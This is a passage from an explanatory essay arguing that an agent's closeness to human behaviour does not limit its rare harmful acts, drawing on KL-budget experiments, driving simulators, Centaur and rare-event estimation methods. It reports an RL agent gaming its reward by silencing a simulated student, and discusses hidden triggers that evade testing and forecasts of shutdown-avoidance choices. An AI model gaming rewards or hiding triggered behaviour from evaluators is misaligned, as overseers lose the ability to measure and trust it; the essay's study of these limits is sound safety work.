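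The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work well because the agent ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy. The researchers instead built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole episode could not exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward.

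With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. Empty replies from the student counted as neutral, which reliably earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it couldn't force the student into silence, but it used nearly all 10 trying and had moderate success. In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After a few silences, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence.

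Doubling the length of episodes while keeping the same total KL budget lowered the average KL per token. But the silences were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain if its original probability was 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess, because they didn't measure how often real teachers do this.

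GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's own teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimizer can find a simple, unusual behavior that the imitator doesn't rule out, and then continue it with little additional divergence from the imitator. It doesn't show that reward-seeking in general is simple enough to require only a small divergence, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment also included only six agents in one invented setting, and a teacher staying silent is much less serious than a catastrophe.

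### Replies and related work

In a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter doubted that imitation is the weak point. The commenter argued that if an agent can work out from past rewards what will be rewarded in a new situation, it can probably also work out what behavior would be normal in that situation. Another replied that rewards carry over to new situations better than behavior does, since people can recognize a cured disease as a success even if the cure involved steps they would never have taken themselves.

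The reply seems right for an agent meant to outperform people, since its developer wants it to take unfamiliar steps. The first commenter has a point about the builder in the cellar, because most players would know what normal behavior is. But the theorem applies even when the imitator assigns by far the most probability to normal behavior, and an optimizer needs only the small probability left over.

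Another comment compared the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for people to notice. The commenter suggested measuring KL at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation, because "the teacher said nothing for the entire lesson" looks strange in a summary even if each silence looks ordinary. This might have caught the silent teacher, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

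*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead builds caution into the reward model, which is trained to give low scores to answers whose quality is uncertain. Removing the KL penalty made a language model perform much worse with an ordinary reward model but better with the pessimistic one, even though the language model then ended up far from the original. This is encouraging evidence that caution about reward can prevent some of the failures that KL penalties are meant to prevent. But average performance on ordinary prompts doesn't show what happens in rare situations, and if an agent is free to move far from human behavior, the fact that people rarely do harm doesn't limit how often the agent will.

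### When closeness does limit rare acts

The inference from closeness to safety is valid if, in every situation the agent can reach, it never does anything more than k times as often as people would. This cap has to be relative to people themselves, not to a model that imitates them. If an imitator flattens a town in 0.5 percent of sessions, an agent capped at twice the imitator's rate may do so in 1 percent. The cap also has to cover situations that only the agent gets into or that an opponent creates, because it gives no protection in situations it leaves out, even if they become common. It has to apply to complete sessions, or be so tight at each step that the ratios don't multiply into a large one.

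Even then, the cap ensures that the agent rarely does something only if people rarely do it. If 3 percent of people would wreck the neighbor's house to get out of the cellar, a cap of 2 allows the agent to wreck it up to 6 percent of the time.

Testing can't establish such a cap without further assumptions. A developer could in principle test for a single named event. If the agent flattened no towns in about 1.5 billion sessions, for example, that would show with 95 percent confidence that its rate of doing so is below two in a billion. But the cap has to hold for every event, including ones nobody has named, and Gilbert and McMillan prove that no finite number of samples is enough to verify this. They were studying differential privacy, which caps how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, but the mathematics is the same. Two systems can behave identically except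 in one extremely rare outcome, whose probability is within the cap for only one of them. Telling them apart takes roughly as many samples as it takes for that outcome to appear, and the outcome can be arbitrarily rare.

They also show that a tester can check a weaker cap, one that allows exceptions with a total probability of δ, but this takes at least about 1/δ² samples. The exceptions could all be sessions in which a town is flattened, so δ would have to be around one in a billion, and the test would need about 10¹⁸ sessions. They show that a tester can check a strict cap too, given a full description of both distributions and if no outcome in them is too improbable, but nobody has such a description of how people play.

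Reverse KL has the same problem. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, prove that no method can estimate it reliably for all pairs of distributions unless there is already a limit on the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose the builder digs through a certain kind of wall half the time, and a developer watches 300 people at such a wall, none of whom dig through it. If one person in 2,000 does it, this result has an 86 percent chance of occurring, and the reverse KL is 3.1 nats. If the probability is e^(−1000), the result is practically certain and the reverse KL is 499 nats. With only 300 observations, the developer can hardly distinguish the two cases.

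A developer can sometimes design the cap in instead of measuring it. Suppose ten players, chosen at random, each write a complete plan for the builder's situation, and a program picks one for the builder to carry out exactly. If one human plan in a billion would flatten the town, the chance that at least one of the ten would is at most ten in a billion, so the builder's chance of flattening it is no higher, however badly the program chooses. This guarantees a cap of 10 relative to people, and nobody needs to know how people's plans are distributed. But every session requires the work of ten people, which is presumably the labor the company wanted the builder to replace.

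## Systems that match people on average and depart from them under unusual conditions

Few companies will pay ten people to plan every session, so most developers will have to judge an agent by its scores and by tests of its behavior. Several studies have measured both for the same human-like systems. Most of these systems drive simulated cars, and one predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

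### A realistic driver with more collisions

The program SMART learns from recorded traffic to predict how each road user will move next. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* compares a version of SMART trained on about 1,250 hours of driving with two agents that learned mainly through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent practices with copies of itself. Each copy earned a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road. Self-play training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving.

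One self-play agent was trained without human driving data. For the other, the researchers trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalized the agent for departing from that model's behavior. On its own, the imitation model reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 percent of test scenes, compared with 97 percent for the agent it guided.

In the main test, each program drove one car through 10,000 new nine-second scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the program's fault if its car drove into a vehicle in front. The researchers also calculated Waymo's realism score, which uses the simulated futures to estimate how probable the recorded one is. They then repeated the collision test in the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed.

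| Program | Human driving copied | Realism score | At-fault collisions, ordinary scenes | At-fault collisions, busiest scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Self-play alone | none | 0.680 | 2.1% | 4.9% |

SMART was the most realistic of the three, but in ordinary scenes it caused more than twice as many collisions as the agent with 30 minutes of human data. Its 1.6 percent chance of a collision in nine seconds works out to about one collision every nine minutes. Replaying the original human drivers' movements in the simulator gave a collision rate of 0.0 percent.

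The same check shows that paths can stay close to people's on average and still include more collisions. The self-play agents choose from a fixed set of movements. Rounding people's movements to the nearest available ones shifted their paths by only ten centimeters on average, but the collision rate rose from 0.0 to 0.4 percent because a small shift is sometimes enough to touch a stationary car.

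Adding 30 minutes of human data made the self-play agent more realistic and cut its at-fault collisions by about two-thirds. Without human data, the agent rushed, finishing an average scene in 3.8 seconds instead of 6.4, and squeezed through narrow gaps. Its collisions were also more violent, with 23 percent changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 2 percent for the agent with human data. The most realistic of the three programs was still not the safest, though the study doesn't show that realism and safety conflict.

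The researchers also penalized the self-play agents directly for crashing, which gave the agents an advantage unrelated to how much they resembled people. The agents drew on more human recordings than the 30 minutes of human data, because their maps, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. With only ten such scenes to practice in, the agent with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision 14 percent of the time.

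### Traffic that cannot react

Replayed traffic makes the test unfair to every program. A real driver would slow down for a car that hesitates at a junction, but a recorded car repeats its original movements regardless of what the program does. Counting only at-fault collisions removes cases where a recorded car hits the program's car from behind, but not cases where a recorded car cuts in front of it with no room to stop.

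A second test suggests that SMART's collisions had causes besides traffic that couldn't react to it. When SMART controlled every road user, so that all of them could react, its overall collision rate was 6.1 percent, compared with 4.4 percent among recorded cars, perhaps because each copy had to deal with the others' mistakes. The rate for the agent with 30 minutes of human data fell from 2.0 percent among recorded cars to 0.2 percent among its own copies, so most of its collisions probably did come from traffic that ignored it.

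Doing well among copies doesn't prove that an agent is safe around people either, because copies can share habits that nobody else has. The researchers also trained agents only among recorded cars. These agents caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with recorded traffic, but had a collision rate of 0.8 to 1.2 percent among their own copies. Agents from each kind of training did best in the kind of traffic they had trained in.

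In the 200 busiest scenes, the agent with 30 minutes of human data and SMART had at-fault collision rates of 2.6 and 2.7 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The paper says that the self-play agents with human data kept their lead by the same margins, and they did remain far better at reaching their destination without trouble (93 percent of runs with 30 minutes of data, compared with 43 percent for SMART). But the agent's collision rate had nearly quadrupled from ordinary to busy scenes, while SMART's had risen by about two-thirds. So the collision rate in ordinary scenes was a poor guide to which program would do better in harder ones, even though collision rates are much closer than realism scores to what a safety engineer cares about.

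The researchers suspect their agents had too little practice with difficult encounters, because the recorded training scenes are short and most involve little interaction.

### Human-like statistics from drivers that keep crashing

A realism score can miss even common failures. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models of highway drivers. Three were neural networks trained to copy drivers recorded on German motorways. Three used traffic engineers' formulas, with some settings fitted to the same recordings. The other two accelerated and swerved at random.

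The researchers compared each model with people on speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead, and speed relative to that car. For each quantity, they calculated the KL divergence between the human and simulated distributions, then averaged the four results.

| Model | How it drives | Average KL | Crash rate | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Cloned from people | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
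| Unif | At random | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Unif-W | At random, with wider swerves | 0.06 | 98% | 87% |
| MDN | Learned from people | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Attention | Learned from people | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| Gipps | By formula | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| Krauß | By formula | 0.29 | 0% | 0% |
| IDM | By formula | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |

A low KL divergence means a close match, so by this measure the model closest to human driving crashed 63 percent of the time, and the second-closest drove at random. The three models that almost never crashed ranked last. But when Jiang and colleagues watched the simulated traffic, they thought those three looked the most like real driving.

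Like other pooled statistics, this measure ignores when things happen, so a driver who brakes at the wrong moments can still match people closely.

Other measures ranked the models differently. One reduced each path to a few numbers, then compared the variation among the simulated drivers' paths with the variation among people's. The mismatch was about 6 for the Gipps and Krauß models, 52 for the cloned driver and more than 2,000 for the random ones. With this measure, a developer would have seen immediately that the random drivers were a poor match, but would have had to know in advance to trust it over the other.

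The formulas avoid crashes because their designers built caution into them. In the Krauß model, a car never exceeds

v₁ + (d − v₁τ) / ((v + v₁)/(2b) + τ)

where v is its own speed, v₁ is the speed of the car ahead, d is the gap between them, τ is the driver's reaction time and b is the hardest braking allowed. Take two cars at 30 meters a second, 15 meters apart, with a reaction time of one second and braking of 3.4 m/s². The limit is then about 28.5 meters a second, so the car behind has to slow down. If the car ahead has stopped and the gap is zero, the limit is zero. The formula gives an answer for every gap, including gaps that no recorded driver ever let happen. A cloned network has only learned what to do at the gaps in its data.

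These networks were simple. The cloned one had two layers of 64 units and learned from 1.7 million separate moments without practicing in traffic. It also chose continuous accelerations, the setting in which Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow exponentially. SMART also learned from people and crashed far less, so the result is stronger evidence about the measure than about imitation in general.

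Jiang and colleagues mainly asked which models make good practice partners for a self-driving car. Cars trained among the well-behaved formula drivers generally did worse when they met the erratic learned ones, apparently because they had too little practice with trouble. Cars trained among the learned drivers coped fairly well with both. Training among the random drivers didn't help, apparently because a car could learn nothing from their behavior.

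### Ordinary highway scenes and difficult ones

*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest comparison of ordinary and rare situations. The researchers tested simulated drivers on 20-second recordings of ordinary highway traffic and on difficult scenes that they generated. Safety engineers designed 25 types of difficult scene, in which a scripted car does something awkward, such as cutting in suddenly or braking hard. Software then varied details such as the cars' positions and speeds and how aggressive the scripted car was.

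The researchers trained several drivers with the same network design. One was an ordinary clone. Another learned by closed-loop imitation, driving through the whole scene in simulation and receiving a penalty based on how far it ended up from the recorded path. This teaches a driver to recover from its own slips, which an ordinary clone never practices. Other drivers received a penalty for colliding or leaving the road, with or without closed-loop imitation. The table gives the share of simulated road users that collided.

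| Training | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.1% | 17.0% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.9% | 12.1% |
| Imitation and penalties, ordinary scenes only | 0.4% | 9.6% |
| Imitation and penalties, ordinary and difficult scenes | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Penalties without imitation | 0.2% | 4.3% |

The ordinary clone failed everywhere, so any test would have ruled it out. Closed-loop imitation fixed most of its problems in ordinary traffic, but the new driver was still almost 14 times as likely to collide in difficult scenes as in ordinary ones. Its collision rate in ordinary scenes was 0.89 percent, and if one scene in 1,000 were difficult, its overall rate would be only 0.90 percent.

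The two drivers that combined imitation with penalties are the most useful pair to compare, because they differed only in the scenes they were trained on. In ordinary traffic they had the same collision rate, and after five seconds both were about five meters from where the real car had been. In difficult scenes, one collided more than two and a half times as often as the other, a difference that a developer could hardly have detected from the ordinary scenes alone.

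Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, which was to give extra weight in training to the ordinary recordings in which the imitator had collided or left the road. The collision rate in difficult scenes fell only from 9.6 to 9.0 percent. The recordings probably contained too few situations like the difficult ones for the extra weight to help much.

Practice with generated scenes partly carried over to other kinds of dangerous scenes. On 11 types of scene that no driver had trained on, the driver with the most varied practice collided 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 11.8 percent for the driver trained only by imitation.

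A driver trained with penalties and no imitation also had few collisions, but it drove nothing like a person. After five seconds it was on average 57 meters from where the real car had been, partly because it slowed down to avoid penalties. Other drivers on a real highway would have to adjust to this behavior.

The study shows that the imitator's good record in ordinary traffic was a poor guide to how it would cope when another car cut in. It doesn't show that the imitator was worse than people in difficult scenes, because no people drove them. The imitator's collision rate of 12 percent may even be close to human, since it is not far from the very rough figure of one crash in ten dangerous moments from SHRP2, though that study counted events differently.

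### Centaur and the limits of human memory

Psychologists can change a situation much more drastically than a car cutting in does, by asking for something completely different. In 2025, Marcel Binz's research group presented Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), the group wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than ten million decisions by participants, and further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, on this text. Each text covered one participant's whole session, so Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one.

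Centaur predicted choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Its developers report that it also worked for people whose data they had held back, for experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure, and for entirely new subject areas. These checks are broader than those behind most human-likeness scores, because several were designed to differ from the training data.

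*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the developers' checks weren't severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail. It also reports that Centaur produces "wildly implausible behaviour" when a researcher makes simple changes to an experiment or gives it absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues tested the public version of Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The notice gives no figures, so it is evidence of a gap but not of its size.

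The critics argue that Centaur departs from human behavior because it lacks the basic limits of a human mind. People forget things because their memory is limited, and no instruction can make them react faster than their nerves allow. These limits apply in every experiment, including ones that nobody has run yet. Centaur's training data contain only the effects of these limits on people's choices. It can reproduce those effects in an experiment that resembles its training data, but nothing keeps it within human limits when the experiment changes. For example, its training texts could be up to about 32,000 tokens long, and a language model can access any part of such a text, while a person has to remember it.

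Absurd instructions are arguably an unfair test of Centaur, because people also behave strangely when a psychologist asks for something ridiculous. That defense is reasonable for a research tool whose users want it to work, but it is less reassuring for an agent that strangers can instruct, since some of them will look for instructions that make it misbehave.

The builder could also lack human limits. A player who starts knocking down houses will eventually get tired, feel guilty or go to bed. The builder sees only that the recording ends and doesn't learn why, so if it starts knocking down houses, it may not stop.

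Da Pelo and colleagues raise a different objection, that matching people's choices doesn't show that a system thinks as people do. They used the two-step task, a standard experiment in which a person's first choice affects which options come next. Other language models, with no special training on the task, matched people's choices about as well as Centaur when given documents describing how the task works. In some cases the difference wasn't statistically significant.

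A safe agent, unlike a model meant to explain the human mind, doesn't need to think like a person. But how a system works does affect what it does in situations nobody has tried. Several differently built models can earn nearly the same score on the two-step task, and a developer can't tell from that score which of them would still behave like a person if the task changed.

### Which failures more ordinary testing would find

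A developer could have discovered some of these problems just by running more ordinary tests and counting the failures. At SMART's rate, 10,000 ordinary scenes contain about 160 at-fault collisions, while 200 scenes contain about three. The highway clones' failures would have appeared within a handful of runs. Both kinds of failure happened in normal use, but the realism score either gave them little weight or left them out.

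Ordinary testing would not have found the imitator's weakness in difficult scenes, because somebody had to design a scene in which a car cuts in. Another thousand experiments like those in Centaur's training data would not have revealed that it can exceed human memory. Its developers had already tried changing the story, the structure and the subject, but critics still found changes that these checks had missed.

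More human data helps with one of these problems. When researchers trained SMART on 30 minutes of driving, it caused collisions in 12.5 percent of ordinary scenes and 24.5 percent of the busiest ones. With 52 days of driving and some further training, the rates fell by similar proportions, to 1.6 and 2.7 percent. This is the best evidence here for the defenders of imitation. If the builder gets better at ordinary play after a company retrains it on more video, it has probably also improved in situations that are merely uncommon.

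That inference is weaker between agents trained in different ways, as the comparison of SMART with the self-play agents showed. It is also weaker for situations that the recordings don't contain. The 200 busiest scenes came from the same collection of recordings as the rest, so SMART had learned from similar traffic. By contrast, the builder's video never shows anyone bricked into a cellar, and more video of the same kind may not show it either.

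The collision rates themselves don't apply to games, because a car has a second or two to correct a mistake, while a builder that falls into a courtyard can usually take its time climbing out. The builder's task is harder in other ways. The self-play agents received the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, whereas the builder has to work out from the image on its screen whether a wall is rock or part of somebody's house.

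The method of Zhang and colleagues would also work here. A company could train two builders on the same video and penalize both for breaking other players' blocks, but let only one of them practice being walled in next to a neighbor's house. If the two then earned the same human-likeness score but one destroyed far more houses while escaping from a cellar, the company would know that its score does not detect the difference.

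## Estimating the probability of behavior too rare to observe

Comparing two builders in a cellar shows which is worse there, but not how often the better one will wreck a house after release. That probability may be too small to measure by watching. Researchers have several methods for estimating such probabilities, but all replace the missing observations with an assumption, and the estimate can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.

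### The rule of three

The simplest method is to run the agent many times and count its failures. If it fails in a fraction p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who has seen none can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. The highest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

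Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1 percent. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n, so a developer who saw one failure in 300 trials would need about 170 more trials without another to bring the limit back to 1 percent.

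Suppose a player bricks the builder into a cellar once in 10,000 episodes. To show that the trapped builder wrecks the house next door less than 1 percent of the time, the developer needs to observe 300 such cases without a failure. That takes about 3 million ordinary episodes, or 300 if the developer sets up the cellars on purpose. Staging works only if the developer has thought of this situation and the staged cellars are a fair sample of the ones players build.

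Staging can't measure a car's overall rate of fatal crashes, because nobody can list every way a car can crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to measure it. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Strictly, the count should start again whenever the software changes.

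Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made a more general argument in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They were concerned with systems such as flight controls, for which regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and its testers began by considering every failure rate equally likely. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is then

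t / (t + s)

A program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of surviving another year, but only about a 1 in 114,000 chance of surviving a billion hours. A test of practical length therefore supports only modest claims. For a stronger claim, most of the confidence must come from what engineers believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as the record of similar products and the quality of the development process, and thought it too weak to support a figure like one in a billion.

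Counting works only if future use resembles the test. If the builder wrecks a house whenever somebody types a certain word, and nobody types it in 3 million test episodes, the rule of three correctly implies that such episodes are rare under those conditions. But that estimate no longer applies once a player discovers the word and types it every day.

### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, a developer can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur and still estimate the failure rate in normal use:

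1. Choose how often each situation x will occur in the test. Call this frequency q(x), and the real frequency P(x).
2. Run n episodes, drawing situations with the test frequencies.
3. Give each episode the weight P(x)/q(x), so a situation that the test makes 1,000 times as common counts for a thousandth as much.
4. Add up the weights of the episodes that ended in failure, and divide by n.

As a formula, with Fᵢ equal to 1 if episode i ended in failure and 0 otherwise:

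failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ Fᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For example, the developer runs 1,000 episodes and starts half of them in a cellar. Cellars normally come up once in 10,000 episodes, so each cellar episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Each ordinary episode has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. If the builder wrecks a house in 20 of the 500 cellar episodes and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is (20 × 0.0002)/1,000, or four in a million. With plain sampling, the developer would need 250,000 episodes on average to see one such failure.

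The estimate is less precise than it looks. If the agent had wrecked a house in just one ordinary episode, the estimate would have risen by 2/1,000, making it about 500 times higher. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.6 percent in ordinary play. The method saves effort only when the developer already knows which situations are dangerous.

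Importance sampling also requires the developer to know how often each situation occurs in real use. If players build cellars ten times as often as the developer thinks, the estimate for cellars is ten times too low. A situation that never comes up in the test adds nothing to the estimate, however badly the agent would behave in it. The method therefore assumes that the test includes every situation in which the agent might fail, and a developer can't check this for situations nobody has listed.

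### The Driving Intelligence Test

The University of Michigan's Driving Intelligence Test applies importance sampling to self-driving cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents the original version. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method in more detail, and *Part II* gives the results.

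The test needs simulated traffic that is dangerous about as often as real traffic. Traffic built only from traffic engineers' formulas would be unrealistically safe, so the researchers added human error. At every step, each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking something for a while, such as a neighboring vehicle or a traffic light. The researchers chose the errors based on studies of real crashes, which attribute about 41 percent of crashes to failures to notice something, 33 percent to bad decisions, 11 percent to poor execution and 7 percent to sleep.

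Liu and colleagues then compared the simulated crashes with Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. They repeatedly adjusted the probability of each error and reran the simulation to bring the mix of crash types close to the real one. The final simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. Because they had tuned the simulation to the same records, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked, although they say it confirms the simulation's fidelity. The simulation will also leave out the many minor crashes that never reach such records.

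Next, the software makes dangerous maneuvers more common. At each moment, it multiplies the probability of each maneuver a nearby vehicle might make by the estimated chance that the maneuver would cause a crash with the car being tested, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and the rest keep driving normally. In the 2025 version, the software made the challenger's dangerous maneuvers up to 3,000 times as probable, but capped their probability at 10 percent at intersections and 1 percent elsewhere.

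Suppose a driver would run a particular red light once in 100,000 opportunities. The test raises that probability to 3 percent, so a crash that follows is given a weight of 1/3,000 of a crash. If the crash required two such maneuvers, their weights are multiplied, and it counts as 1/9,000,000 of a crash.

The researchers used the test on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, which drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated track with traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimated one crash every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. They note that the program may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

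Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a program this unsafe, since 100,000 miles of plain simulation would contain about 300 crashes. The trial shows that the method can find faults in a complete driving program, but not that it gives an accurate crash rate for a car about as safe as a human driver, which is the case where a developer would need it.

The faults themselves are better evidence for the method. In one roundabout, the car got stuck after another vehicle edged into its path, but only when the two were in particular positions. The researchers had not been looking for this fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it after hearing of it. The car also took its right of way even when other drivers clearly weren't going to stop. And it halted in the middle of a left turn for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software didn't account for traffic lights. The crash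 rate would not reflect all of these faults, since Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the car got stuck.

The test assumes that the simulated traffic contains every kind of danger at about the right frequency. Danger in this simulation comes from drivers who overlook things, so a ladder falling off a truck would never appear. The test also assumes that the situations that are hard for people are the ones that are hard for the car, because the software estimates the chance of a crash from a model of human driving instead of the car being tested. If the car had a weakness that no person has, such as braking hard whenever it is behind a van with a certain logo, the software would not rate the van as dangerous and would not make it more common. A logo couldn't have had any effect in this trial, because the researchers gave the driving program the exact positions of other vehicles instead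 of camera images.

The same researchers also staged tests of 14 driving skills. Autoware.Universe passed a different six in each version of the study. In 2025 it failed 14 of 46 cases in which a car cut in, and passed all 53 in which it had to turn left across traffic. In 2026 it passed all 36 cut-in cases but had some collisions when turning left. The set of cases changed between versions, which may explain some of the difference.

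For the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues designed a method to calculate how confident a tester can be after the car passes every case. The method assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and it defines "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. But in the cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The confidence then comes from assuming that no failure lies between tested cases. A fault like the one in the roundabout, which needs two vehicles in particular positions, could easily lie there.

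### Forecasting from the most dangerous cases observed

Counting harmful outcomes treats all harmless ones alike, even those that nearly caused harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near-misses. A language model chooses its words at random according to probabilities it computes, so a developer can measure how likely a harmful answer was even when the model gave a harmless one. The paper calls the chance that a given request produces the harmful behavior the request's elicitation probability.

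They found that the highest elicitation probabilities often rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose that the most dangerous request in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many requests, the exponent shrinks from −6 to −4, two-thirds of its previous size. If every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then produce the harmful answer about 1.7 percent of the time.

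They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the sample and the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then extend the line to forecast rarer scores. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the largest values from many distributions follow one of only a few patterns.

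They tested this on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time.

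An average error of a factor of 50 is large, but zero failures in 1,000 tests can't distinguish a probability of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion.

Jones and colleagues also varied the instructions that a developer gives a model before users see it, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were much closer in this experiment, with an average error of about 15 percent. The average error rose to a factor of about 1.5 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had made a bad choice more likely than not. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match what it does in more open-ended situations.

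The method would suit the builder, because its policy also gives a probability to every action. A developer could replay 1,000 visits to other players' houses and see how likely the builder was to strike the wall on each visit. To find the probability of a sequence of blows, the developer would multiply the probabilities the policy gave to each blow in turn.

The forecasts depend on only ten observations, so a different sample can change them considerably. In one application, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as the sample contained, and they hope the same line will extend to billions. They also assume that future requests come from the same source as past ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt.

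A hidden trigger breaks the pattern the forecast depends on. Suppose the builder always wrecks any house with a certain word on a sign outside, and one house in 100,000 has such a sign. A sample of 1,000 visits has only a 1 percent chance of including such a house. The ten most dangerous visits in the sample would probably involve something else, such as walls that look like cliffs. A line fitted to those ten visits could accurately forecast how dangerous such walls can get, but it would contain no information about the sign.

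### Estimating from a model's internal activity

A developer can also examine the agent's activations, which are the numbers its neural network computes, layer by layer, as it turns input into output. These may show how a rare output could come about even if the developer never sees one.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, tests this idea on three very small language models. Wu and Hilton gave the models random sequences of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They tried eight kinds of input, such as English words and fragments of computer code. For each kind, they picked 256 tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They knew the true probabilities from running each model about 4.3 billion times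 on each kind of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the rare token more likely, then weighted the results. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works without finding any input that produces the token.

To see how QLD works, suppose the builder digs into a neighbor's wall only when two internal signals are high at once. In 1,000 recorded moments, each signal is high ten times, but never at the same time as the other. If the signals are independent, the developer can pair every recorded value of one with every recorded value of the other. Both signals are high in 100 of the resulting million combinations, so the estimated probability of digging is 1 in 10,000. QLD does the same with two parts of a model's final activations, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion combinations.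 If the two parts aren't independent, the estimate can be far too high or too low.

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. All three beat a simple bell-curve method, which was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which the scoring formula can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them.

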